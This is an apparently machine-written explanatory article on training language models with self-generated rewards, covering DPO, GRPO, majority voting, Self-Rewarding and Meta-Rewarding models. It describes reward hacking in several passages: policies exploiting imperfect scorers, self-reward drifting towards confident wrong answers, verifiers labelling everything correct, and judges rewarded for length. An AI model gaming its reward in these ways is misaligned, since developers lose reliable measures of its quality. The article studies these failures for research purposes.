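# Self-reward: training a language model on feedback it gives itself

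## What is self-reward, and how does it differ from training with an outside judge?

In self-reward training, a language model learns from scores it gives its own answers, so the same weights produce an answer and determine its score. In most other training, the scores come from outside the model, either from people who compare answers, a second network that imitates those people, or a program that checks results against an answer key. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method for chat assistants. Its model wrote answers, graded them, and was then trained on the grades.

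### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Sampling one token after another produces a full answer, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of that answer. For any prompt *x*, the model defines a probability distribution over answers *y*, written π(*y*|*x*). In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on what it tries, this distribution is called a policy. An answer sampled from the policy during training is a rollout, and its score is the reward, *r*(*x*,*y*).

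Training tries to raise the average reward. Doing only that is risky, because a policy free to go anywhere tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

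The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A learned scorer is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing a single high-scoring answer. Some recent recipes drop the penalty anyway. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics before other subjects, omits it to encourage exploration.

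This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals β log *Z*(*x*) − β *D*_KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

The optimum multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose an answer starts at 40% and has a reward of 1, while every other answer has a reward of 0. With β = 1, its weight becomes 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.09 against 0.6 for the rest, so its probability rises to 64%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 83%. An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. In practice, *Z* is a sum over far too many possible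 answers to compute, so training algorithms move towards the optimum in steps.

### Two outside sources of reward

For open-ended requests the standard source is a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a scoring function under the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred:

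$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means adjusting the network until it gives high probability to the choices people actually made. After that it can score any number of answers that no person has read. Training a policy against such a network is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

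When a task has a checkable result, a program can do the scoring. A verifiable reward gives a fixed amount for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes using such rewards for mathematics. The model must put its final answer in a box, and a rule compares it with the known solution. A further reward covers correct formatting. The developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs, and because retraining them takes computing power. The laboratory had combined both methods a month earlier, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Rules and compilers scored whatever they could, and a trained reward model handled questions without a definite answer, such as creative writing.

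### DPO and GRPO

Two algorithms for turning rewards into weight updates recur throughout the literature on self-reward.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 paper, starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward. That gives *r* = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable *Z* cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs, with *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one:

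$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model, and its loss is the same whether the preference came from the model itself or from an outside judge.

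Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of *G* rollouts for one prompt and compares each with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

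If two of eight rollouts are correct and earn 1, each of them gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average ones less likely, and a cap limits how far one step can go. When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal, and *Reasoning Curriculum* filters such groups out.

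*DeepSeek-R1* used GRPO with rule-based rewards, but the first GRPO experiments used a learned reward model. With 64 rollouts per question, they raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Because the algorithm can use any number attached to a rollout as its reward, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of optimiser as a separate design decision from the source of the reward, which is what self-reward changes.

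### The self-reward loop

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines self-reward as a design in which a policy improves iteratively on its own feedback, "without relying on additional rules or external models". The definition covers both rewards that draw on the model's existing abilities and rewards learned from data or from the model's internal states. It is strict if read literally, and the system that made the idea well known started from human-written examples.

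Other surveys classify self-reward differently. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, groups it with compilers, rules and knowledge bases as automated feedback, since none of these needs a person to label each answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, separate "intrinsic" rewards, which come from the model's own outputs and probabilities, from "external" ones such as a compiler's result. This second distinction is the better guide to what can go wrong, because a compiler is independent of the model and stays the same when the model changes.

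One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The current policy, π_t, writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same π_t supplies the scores. It may grade each answer in words and points, or the score may be how many of the other answers agree with it, or how probable the model finds it.
3. DPO or GRPO uses the scores to adjust the weights, which gives π_{t+1}.
4. The new policy writes the next batch of answers and also scores them.

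Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, formalize self-reward for one simple reward, the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer, *r_t*(*x*,*y*) = log π_t(*y*|*x*). In round *t*, the current model is both the scorer and the reference policy in the KL penalty. Each round is then a function that takes one model and returns the next, and applying these functions in sequence to the initial model π_0 gives the final model. The only inputs after the start are prompts and the randomness of sampling.

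Self-reward methods differ in how often they update the scorer. Yuan and colleagues had one model label a whole dataset of pairs before training its successor. A method that rewards agreement among answers recomputes the majority at every update, so the target changes with each step.

### Why let a model grade itself?

Arguments for self-reward start from the limits of human feedback. Yuan and colleagues assume that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. They argue that a reward model trained on human preferences may never exceed human level, and that once frozen, it "cannot then learn to improve" while the policy does. If one model is both judge and policy, its judgments might improve along with its answers. Fu and colleagues add that collecting human preferences at scale is expensive. Yang and colleagues note that modern reasoning traces and agent sessions are so long that people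 need more and more time to evaluate them, and that near the edge of expert ability, evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the errors.

The cost argument for self-reward is hard to dispute. The argument that human feedback limits how good a model can become is weaker than it sounds, and Yuan and colleagues present it as a possibility. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Rafailov and colleagues observe that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is much of the reason for training on comparisons. A model could therefore write better than its labellers well before it reached the limit of their ability to judge.

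The ceiling also matters little when a program can check the answers. In an example from He and colleagues, a mathematician takes weeks or years to find a proof that the proof assistant Lean then checks in seconds. The case for self-reward is therefore strongest in tasks that have no such program and too few competent human judges. Even there, Yuan and colleagues expected the mutual improvement of answers and judgments to level off in practice.

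### Fixed supervision and a signal that moves

Self-reward differs from training on a fixed outside signal in who produces the signal, whether it changes with the policy, what limits its quality, and what happens to its errors.

The most obvious difference is what produces the reward. A self-reward can't exist without the policy being trained, while a human preference or an answer key exists before that policy writes anything and would be the same if a different policy were being trained.

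Under self-reward, the signal therefore normally changes whenever the policy does, so the same answer may score 3 out of 5 one week and 5 the next. An answer key, by contrast, never changes, and a frozen reward model gives the same text the same score throughout training.

The contrast isn't strict, though, because an outside reward model can also change during training. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on new rollouts mixed with 10% older data, because an old reward model may not be adequate for the updated policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) presents a method called SAVE, which updates a separate reward model using the policy's answers, without further human labels or outside judges. A self-reward can also stay fixed. Pan and colleagues list one that is the log-probability of an answer under the base model, which doesn't change while the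 policy trains. Whether something independent of the policy constrains the reward is therefore a more reliable test than whether the reward changes during training.

The quality of a reward model is limited by the amount and accuracy of its preference data. A checker is limited by what it can check and how carefully it was built. Yang and colleagues describe rule-based mathematics checkers that reject correct answers in an unfamiliar format, and tests too incomplete to catch a bad program. A self-reward is limited by the model's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. For the rewards that He and colleagues study, which draw on confidence and agreement, that ability is determined by what the model already knows.

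The most consequential difference is what happens to errors, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model answers a mathematics question with a wrong answer A 50% of the time, the right answer B 30%, and another wrong answer C 20%. Let β be 1, and assume each round of training reaches its exact optimum and that its result is the reference for the next round. An outside checker gives a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A or C. The self-reward is the log-probability used by Fu and colleagues. Each self-reward round multiplies an answer's probability π by exp(log π), which is π, so it squares the model's probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1.

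| Round | Right answer B, outside checker | Right answer B, self-reward | Wrong answer A, self-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 54% | 24% | 66% |
| 2 | 76% | 11% | 87% |
| 3 | 90% | 2% | 98% |

If A had been the right answer, self-reward would have taken it to 98% by the third round, slightly ahead of the checker's 95%. Nothing in the self-reward procedure depends on whether A is right.

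Real training takes smaller steps and spreads them over thousands of prompts that affect one another, so the speed here means little, but the direction carries over. He et al. prove a similar result for majority voting, which rewards the most common answer. As long as the leading answer keeps its lead and each update raises its probability, that probability tends to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. They call this dynamic "rich-get-richer".

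Fu and colleagues reach the more hopeful conclusion that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over repeated rounds. However, their theorem on a single update counts the model as failing on a prompt when it gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less, whether or not that answer is correct. By that measure, the self-rewarded model in the table fails at round 0 and succeeds from round 1 onwards, even though it settles on a wrong answer. Success in this sense implies a correct answer only if the model's most probable answer was correct to begin with.

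Fixed supervision has errors too, and a policy under training will learn to exploit them. Optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model can lower the quality it was meant to measure. But a wrong entry in an answer key stays the same during training, and a developer who finds it can correct it. An error in a self-reward changes the weights that produce the next round of scores. Yang and colleagues cite SPELL, a system in which a verifier learned only from its own majority votes, and its errors could build up until it labelled every answer correct. SPELL's developers limited the drift by checking the verifier's updates against rules on questions with known answers, which brought back an outside judge for part of the work.

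### How one survey weighs the options

Pan and colleagues grade the three sources of reward on a number of properties, four of which bear on this comparison:

| | Reward model | Verifiable reward | Self-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation cost | High | Low | Low |
| Risk of reward hacking | Medium | Low | High |
| Generalisation to unfamiliar data | High | Medium | Low |
| Scalability | Medium | High | High |

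Three researchers assigned these grades by judgement after reading more than 250 papers, not by running an experiment to compare the three sources, and several grades are open to argument. The high grade for generalisation is based on one type of reward model, which writes a critique of each reasoning step. Simpler scoring networks generalise poorly, according to the same survey. Verifiable rewards have a low annotation cost only if somebody already has the answers. Yang and colleagues put answer keys on the lowest rung of their ladder of receding supervision, beside individual human judgments, because every new task needs a new key.

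The sharpest disagreement is over scalability. Pan and colleagues rate self-reward as highly scalable because the loop runs without further labelling. But He and colleagues ask whether the signal stays good as training continues. They favour external checks in the long run because a compiler "does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves".

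## What kinds of self-reward are there, and how much outside help remains?

Self-reward includes methods as different as counting votes among sampled answers and reading a score from a network's hidden layers. Pan and colleagues divide them into self-supervised rewards, which use something the model can already do, and learned self-rewards, which come from labelled data or from the model's internal representations. Other surveys use different categories, so two surveys can classify the same system quite differently. Most of the disagreements are about how much outside help a method can use and still count as self-reward.

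### Self-supervised and learned self-rewards

Pan and colleagues list four reward signals as self-supervised: majority voting, the log-probability the base model assigns to an answer, the model's confidence, and its explicit verdicts on its own work. The system of Yuan and colleagues uses explicit verdicts, as does Meta-Rewarding, a successor in which the model also judges its own judgments.

The learned group has two main examples. Fei and colleagues use the DPO-implicit reward, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two versions of a model give an answer, so they need no separate reward model. Guo and colleagues use hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Their scorer applies a linear function to the hidden states of all layers to score each token, and weights the tokens by relevance. They train it on examples labelled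 correct or incorrect.

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times, writing 408 five times and 398 three times. Majority voting gives the five matching answers a reward of 1, but it would have rewarded 398 if that had been more common. A hidden-state scorer instead scores the model's activations for each answer, using weights learned from earlier right and wrong answers.

### Labels in one group, rules in the other

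Pan and colleagues' definition of self-reward excludes additional rules and external models but doesn't mention labels, so a hidden-state scorer fitted to gold labels fits the definition. But when they compare reward types, they credit self-reward with a "self-generated signal, no external labeling", which isn't true of that scorer.

Majority voting has the reverse problem. It needs no labels, but a program has to find the final answer in each rollout and decide whether 1/2 and 0.5 are the same. He and colleagues point out that agreement rewards work only where suitable extraction and comparison rules exist, and many general tasks have none. Taken literally, the definition therefore includes a scorer trained on gold labels but excludes majority voting, the best-known method that uses no labels. Pan and colleagues presumably mean rules that decide what is correct, as an answer key does, so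 a sensible reading allows formatting rules.

Pan and colleagues' survey is more plainly inconsistent about the DPO-implicit reward. In its discussion of reward models, it says this reward differs from self-reward because it derives from a reference model and not from the policy's own outputs. It then classifies Fei and colleagues' method, which uses exactly this reward, as learned self-reward. Dense-Path REINFORCE scores a token by how much more probable it is under a fine-tuned model than under a reference model. The survey also describes this method among reward models, but later names it as a representative self-reward method.

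Dependence on a reference model is a poor criterion for self-reward. The reference is usually an earlier copy of the policy, as is the frozen base model whose log-probabilities Pan and colleagues accept as a self-supervised reward. A better criterion is what made the policy and the reference differ. If human preferences or demonstrations did, the log-ratio of their probabilities carries that human information into the next stage of training, even though no one labels new data.

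A scorer can also be trained without outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization, in which a pretrained model labels a set of examples and then trains on them. This matched training on gold labels on checking grade-school mathematics, on truthfulness and on judging chat answers. The researchers then trained a reward model without human labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower ones on mathematics and coding. A separate network scored the assistant's answers during training, so a strict definition of self-reward would exclude this last step.

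The two-way split therefore combines two separate questions: whether training fits a separate scoring function, and whether it uses outside labels. All four combinations exist. Majority voting has neither a fitted scorer nor labels, and Guo and colleagues' method has both. Internal Coherence Maximization can produce a fitted scorer without human labels. Yuan and colleagues' system has no separate scorer, but human-written seed examples helped teach its model to grade. The question about labels matters more for judging how much a method still depends on human supervision.

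### Is checking your own answer an outside signal?

He and colleagues divide rewards into intrinsic and external, and count certainty and agreement as intrinsic. External rewards include those from compilers, those drawn from unlabelled text, and those for any task in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. They limit the classification to tasks with verifiable answers and deliberately leave out general self-rewarding methods such as Yuan and colleagues'.

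The word "intrinsic" can mislead readers who know older work on reinforcement learning. In that work, as Yang and colleagues note, it describes rewards for curiosity and novelty, which push a policy towards unfamiliar states. A confidence reward does nearly the opposite, because it concentrates probability on what the model already prefers.

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, even though the model checks its own answers, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, most people need a while to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, but anyone can confirm in two lines of arithmetic that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) works. A model that rarely finds the solution may still recognise it reliably, in which case the reward contains information that the model's first guesses lack. He and colleagues report that training on self-verification kept improving the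 model without the collapse they saw with intrinsic rewards.

That result supports treating self-verification separately from confidence more strongly than it supports calling it external. Unlike a compiler, a check that the model performs itself is not independent of the model. Easy checks leave less room for error, but any remaining errors come from weights that training is changing. The difficulty gap is also an old argument for plain self-reward. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (2023) used a model's evaluations of its own text as the reward, based on the observation that evaluating text is simpler for a model than generating it. Pan and colleagues would clearly classify that method as self-supervised.

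Classifications of self-reward can differ widely, as they do for DeepSeekMath-V2, a system that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. He and colleagues cite its self-verification as an example of an external reward. Yang and colleagues classify its verifier as human-grounded because it applies standards of correctness, completeness and rigour that trace back to people. Both descriptions are defensible, since He and colleagues classify by how hard the check is and Yang and colleagues by where its standard came from.

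### A ladder of receding supervision

Yang and colleagues separate the source of the reward from the source of the tasks, and use both to define five levels. At the first level, a person supplies an answer or judgment for every training example. At the second, reward models and other reusable evaluators apply human criteria to many outputs. The third replaces human evaluation with the model's own statistics, an available reference text, or observable results such as a program's output. At the fourth, the system also generates or selects its own tasks. The fifth is an idealised loop in which the policy, its rewards and its tasks all develop together.

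The ladder measures how much people must keep contributing while training runs. By design, it excludes the human knowledge that went into the model and its tools beforehand, and it does not rank methods by capability or reliability. Rewards based on confidence or agreement are on the middle level. Systems like Yuan and colleagues' fall between human-grounded evaluation and that level, because many of them keep a supervised starting point, human-written prompts or a judging format that people designed.

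For systems that write their own questions, it helps to consider the source of the tasks separately from the source of the rewards. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs neither reference answers nor human-written questions. One part of the system proposes problems, another solves them, and majority voting supplies the pseudo-labels. Such a method relies less on outside help for its tasks, but its reward has no more outside evidence behind it than ordinary majority voting. If most rollouts agree on a wrong answer, the method still rewards it.

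### Who decides which answer wins?

Because a method's name is often no guide, borderline cases are easier to classify by asking what decides, at the time of scoring, which answer is better.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, is the best-known forerunner of self-reward. People wrote a short list of principles. In the first stage, a model criticised its own answers against those principles, rewrote them, and was trained on the rewrites. In the second, a language model compared pairs of answers using a principle. A preference model learned from these comparisons, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning trained the policy against it. The second stage is AI feedback rather than self-reward, because the model that compares the answers is separate from the policy and stays fixed while the policy trains. It may well share the policy's blind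 spots, since the two were trained in similar ways. If the current policy made the comparisons and repeated them every round, the method would be much like Yuan and colleagues'.

Yang and colleagues would not consider that change large. They group AI feedback with SSR-Zero, a translation method in which the same pretrained model alternates between translating and judging, because in both cases a language model applies evaluative criteria that people supplied. This grouping works for questions about human input, but it omits the difference between a frozen judge and one that changes during training, which is important for predicting what happens to errors.

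SPIN (short for self-play fine-tuning, 2024) sounds like self-reward and isn't. It starts from a set of prompts with human-written answers. In each round the current model writes its own answer to each prompt, and training then uses the DPO loss with the human answer always preferred and the model's answer always rejected. The model supplies only the losing side. A short calculation shows how much work the human answers do. At the start of a round, the policy equals its reference, so every pair has the same weight and the gradient of the loss is

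$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{human}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The second average is zero, because raising the probability of some of a model's answers must lower that of others by the same total. The remaining term points in exactly the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on the human answers. The model's own samples affect the update only after the policy has moved away from its reference. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones, the method can't improve the model further, so the quality of the demonstrations limits how good the model can become.

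In Absolute Zero (2025), one policy both proposes small programming tasks and solves them, while a Python interpreter runs the code and determines the right answer. If the policy writes a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and gives it the input [3, 1, 3], the interpreter returns [1, 3]. A rollout that predicts [1, 3, 3] gets no reward, regardless of the model's confidence or how many other rollouts agree. The policy also receives a separate reward for proposing tasks of useful difficulty. This reward is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so a task solved in two of eight attempts gets 0.75. The proposal reward depends on the policy's ability, but the interpreter confirms the successes used to calculate it.

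He and colleagues place Absolute Zero among externally grounded methods, as do Yang and colleagues. Pan and colleagues' definition would also exclude it, because the interpreter is an outside rule. Like Absolute Zero, R-Zero trains a proposer, but its solver learns from majority votes. R-Zero rewards the proposer for questions on which the solver is about 50% confident, so a question that splits the rollouts evenly between two wrong answers can earn the maximum reward.

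However, using an interpreter doesn't guarantee that a model's reward is grounded in anything outside the model. Yang and colleagues distinguish tools that help a model work from tools that determine its reward. A model can run Python throughout its reasoning and still be rewarded for matching the majority answer. The code then affects the information available to the model, but not how its answer is graded.

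Good grounding does not guarantee improvement either. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports that training on self-proposed tasks with interpreter-supplied labels roughly doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a fresh exam. The same research program found no clear gain on tasks in software repositories. Two successive generations of a 27-billion-parameter model, trained on its own experience as an agent, failed to beat their starting point. These experiments are weak evidence about whether the approach could work there, because they were small, had some technical failures, and used a larger model that already solved nine in ten of the exam's tasks. But they do show that gains from reliable labels on short programs do not automatically carry over to longer work.

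Text-prediction rewards are the hardest case, because they look almost identical to confidence rewards. Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of ordinary text after some reasoning. A related method, RLP, rewards the reasoning for how much it helps. In simplified form, if *x* is the text so far, *z* the model's reasoning and *w* the token that actually comes next, the reward is

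$$r(z)=\log\pi(w\mid x,z)-\log\pi(w\mid x)$$

Reasoning that raises the probability of the true next token from 10% to 40% earns a reward of log 4, or about 1.39, and reasoning that lowers it from 10% to 5% earns −0.69. The policy computes these probabilities itself, as it does when its reward is the log-probability of its own answer, but here someone else wrote the string it evaluates. He and colleagues count the method as external because becoming confident in the wrong continuation lowers the reward. The text needs no labels, though people wrote most of it.

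A good continuation may differ from the one in a fixed text, so Yang and colleagues warn that a single reference may cover only some of the acceptable answers. A fixed text also provides a weaker outside check when the model has to reconstruct it from its own output. TRANS-ZERO trains a model to translate by having it translate a sentence and then translate the result back, with a reward for preserving the meaning. The original sentence is an outside reference, but a model that simply copied it would also preserve the meaning perfectly, so such a reward needs a further check that the sentence was translated.

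### The help that stays in

Even methods described as data-free use some outside input. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the model starts from broad topic descriptors such as "Abstract Algebra", generates questions, each with a rationale and a candidate answer, and then trains on this output. The descriptors contain very little text, but the model can turn "Abstract Algebra" into sensible exercises only because its pretraining data contained a great deal of algebra.

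Whether to count that earlier help depends partly on the purpose. The ladder leaves it out because it tracks how much supervision a method continues to need. *Position* (2026), a paper on computer vision, argues for disclosing it. The paper proposes a checklist for reporting whether an "unsupervised" method uses pretraining, on what data and at roughly what scale, and recommends testing such methods across different pretraining regimes. The advice applies equally to language models, since a self-reward that works on one base model may depend on something another base model never learned.

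*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) removes even the pretraining text. Two models start from random weights. One proposes programs, a universal Turing machine (a simple computer that can run any program) executes them, and the other model learns to predict the resulting bytes. The first model earns reward for sequences at the edge of what the second can predict. Predictions on natural data, which neither model trained on, improved steadily with computing power. The experiment is a proof of concept and far from a useful assistant, but it takes self-reward to its limit. The remaining outside help is a machine that runs programs correctly and the researchers' choice of learning rules.

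Most self-reward methods are much closer to ordinary supervision, and one form of outside help is easy to overlook because it enters after the reward. In He and colleagues' runs with majority voting, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so a developer could not tell from the reward alone when it was best to stop. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on questions with known answers has used gold labels, even if none entered the training loss. Choosing the batch size or the number of rollouts by validation accuracy also uses gold labels.

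| Method | What decides the reward | Main outside input left |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' system | The policy's verdicts | Seed examples and a grading rubric |
| Majority voting on fixed questions | Agreement among rollouts | Questions and an answer-extraction rule |
| Confidence rewards on fixed questions | The policy's probabilities | Questions |
| Guo and colleagues' hidden-state scorer | A function of hidden states | Correctness labels |
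| *Self-Questioning Language Models* | Agreement among rollouts | A topic and an answer-comparison rule |
| Constitutional AI | A separate preference model | Written principles and helpfulness labels |
| SPIN | The human answer always wins | Human-written answers |
| Absolute Zero | A Python interpreter | The interpreter and task formats |
| RLP | The token that actually comes next | Unlabelled text |
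| Any of these, stopped at peak accuracy | As above | A labelled validation set |

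## How does a model grade its own answers and learn from the grades?

The most direct way to get a reward from a model is to ask it for a written grade. A developer puts a question, a candidate answer and grading instructions into a prompt, and the model writes a short justification followed by a score. Yuan and colleagues trained a chat assistant using such scores, and most later methods that rely on written grades change one part of their procedure.

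### Teaching the model to judge

The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Their human data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked answers. They used 3,200 highly ranked examples to teach the model to follow instructions, and built another 1,630 to teach it to grade answers.

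The grading examples took more work, because the people who ranked the answers hadn't given scores or reasons. The researchers first trained a model on the 3,200 instruction examples alone and asked it to grade the ranked answers. They kept a judgment as a training example only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking.

The rubric awards up to five points, added one at a time. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for dealing usefully with its basic elements. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised answer written as an assistant would write it, and the fifth is for expert quality with nothing superfluous. A model with no grading practice agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it used this additive format, but on only 26.6% when the rubric described five quality levels and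 asked for the best match.

Training on the grading examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. When the researchers ran the whole loop without these examples, the judge gave nearly everything a 4. Answers with tied scores can't form a pair of one preferred and one rejected answer, so two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 with the grading examples. The model trained without the examples still improved, but much less.

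### One round of training

Each round of self-reward has five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, reads eight example prompts and writes new ones.
2. The current policy writes four answers to each new prompt.
3. The same policy grades every answer three times, and the average becomes its reward.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the researchers drop the prompt.
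5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the result starts the next round.

Suppose the four averages are 4.33, 4.00, 3.67 and 3.00. The first and last answers form the training pair, and the middle two go unused. Averaging also makes ties rarer, because a single grade from 0 to 5 has six possible values, while the average of three grades has sixteen.

The model needed the rejected answers to improve. Yuan and colleagues saw no improvement from ordinary fine-tuning on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks, since these answers gave it no information about what to avoid.

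Besides using outside models to write prompts, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop training. Every 200 training steps, they saved a checkpoint and had Claude 2 compare the new checkpoint's answers with the previous one's on 253 validation prompts. Claude 2 did not score any training pairs.

### What three models showed

The first model learned only from the seed data. The second and third each added a round of self-reward. In AlpacaEval 2, the main test, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts.

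| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The second row is the most interesting because the self-generated training pairs contained no grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is a kind of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at grading. That is plausible, but the effect was small. Two rounds of self-reward added 3.0 percentage points to the judge's accuracy, after human-labelled grading data had added 13.6. The test also used answers written by people, whereas in training the judge ranked the model's own answers.

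The first row is harder to interpret because the third shows that answers more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers, both when they supply the training reward and when they score the benchmark. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but the comparison was small and did not correct for length either.

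The model improved only slightly at mathematics, code and reasoning. Its score in these categories on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, rose from 3.83 to 4.17. The researchers attribute the small gain to seed prompts that contained few reasoning tasks, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. The rubric may also be partly responsible, because it rewards relevance, clarity and expert tone, all of which a wrong solution to an equation can have.

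### A judge for the judgments

If the judge hardly improves while the answers get better, it will eventually be unable to grade them well. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) presents a method that trains the judge directly. One model writes answers as the actor, scores them as the judge, and, as the meta-judge, compares two judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, and first trained it on the grading examples from Yuan and colleagues. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times. For each prompt, the researchers chose the answer whose eleven scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it, and had the meta-judge compare the judgments of that answer in pairs.

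A meta-judge may favour whichever judgment comes first, so the researchers gave it each pair in both orders. They also gave less weight to wins from the favoured position. If 60% of all wins went to the judgment shown first, a win from the first position counted as 0.4 and a win from the second as 0.6.

The Bradley–Terry model then converted the weighted wins into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess, for each judgment. The highest- and lowest-scoring judgments formed a DPO pair that taught the model to judge, alongside the usual pairs that taught it to answer.

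The method also limits length. Let *S*_max and *S*_min be the best and worst scores among the answers to one prompt. All answers that score at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

count as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the preferred answer. With scores from 3.0 to 4.6 and ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 4.44. An answer of 1,500 characters that scored 4.5 would therefore beat one of 2,400 characters that scored 4.6. The rejected answer is the longest one near the bottom, here among those scoring 3.16 or less. Setting ρ to zero turns the rule off.

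The main measure was AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. It rose from 22.9% for the original model to 39.4%. A version with length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%.

| | Without meta-judge | With meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| After training on grading examples | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
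| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

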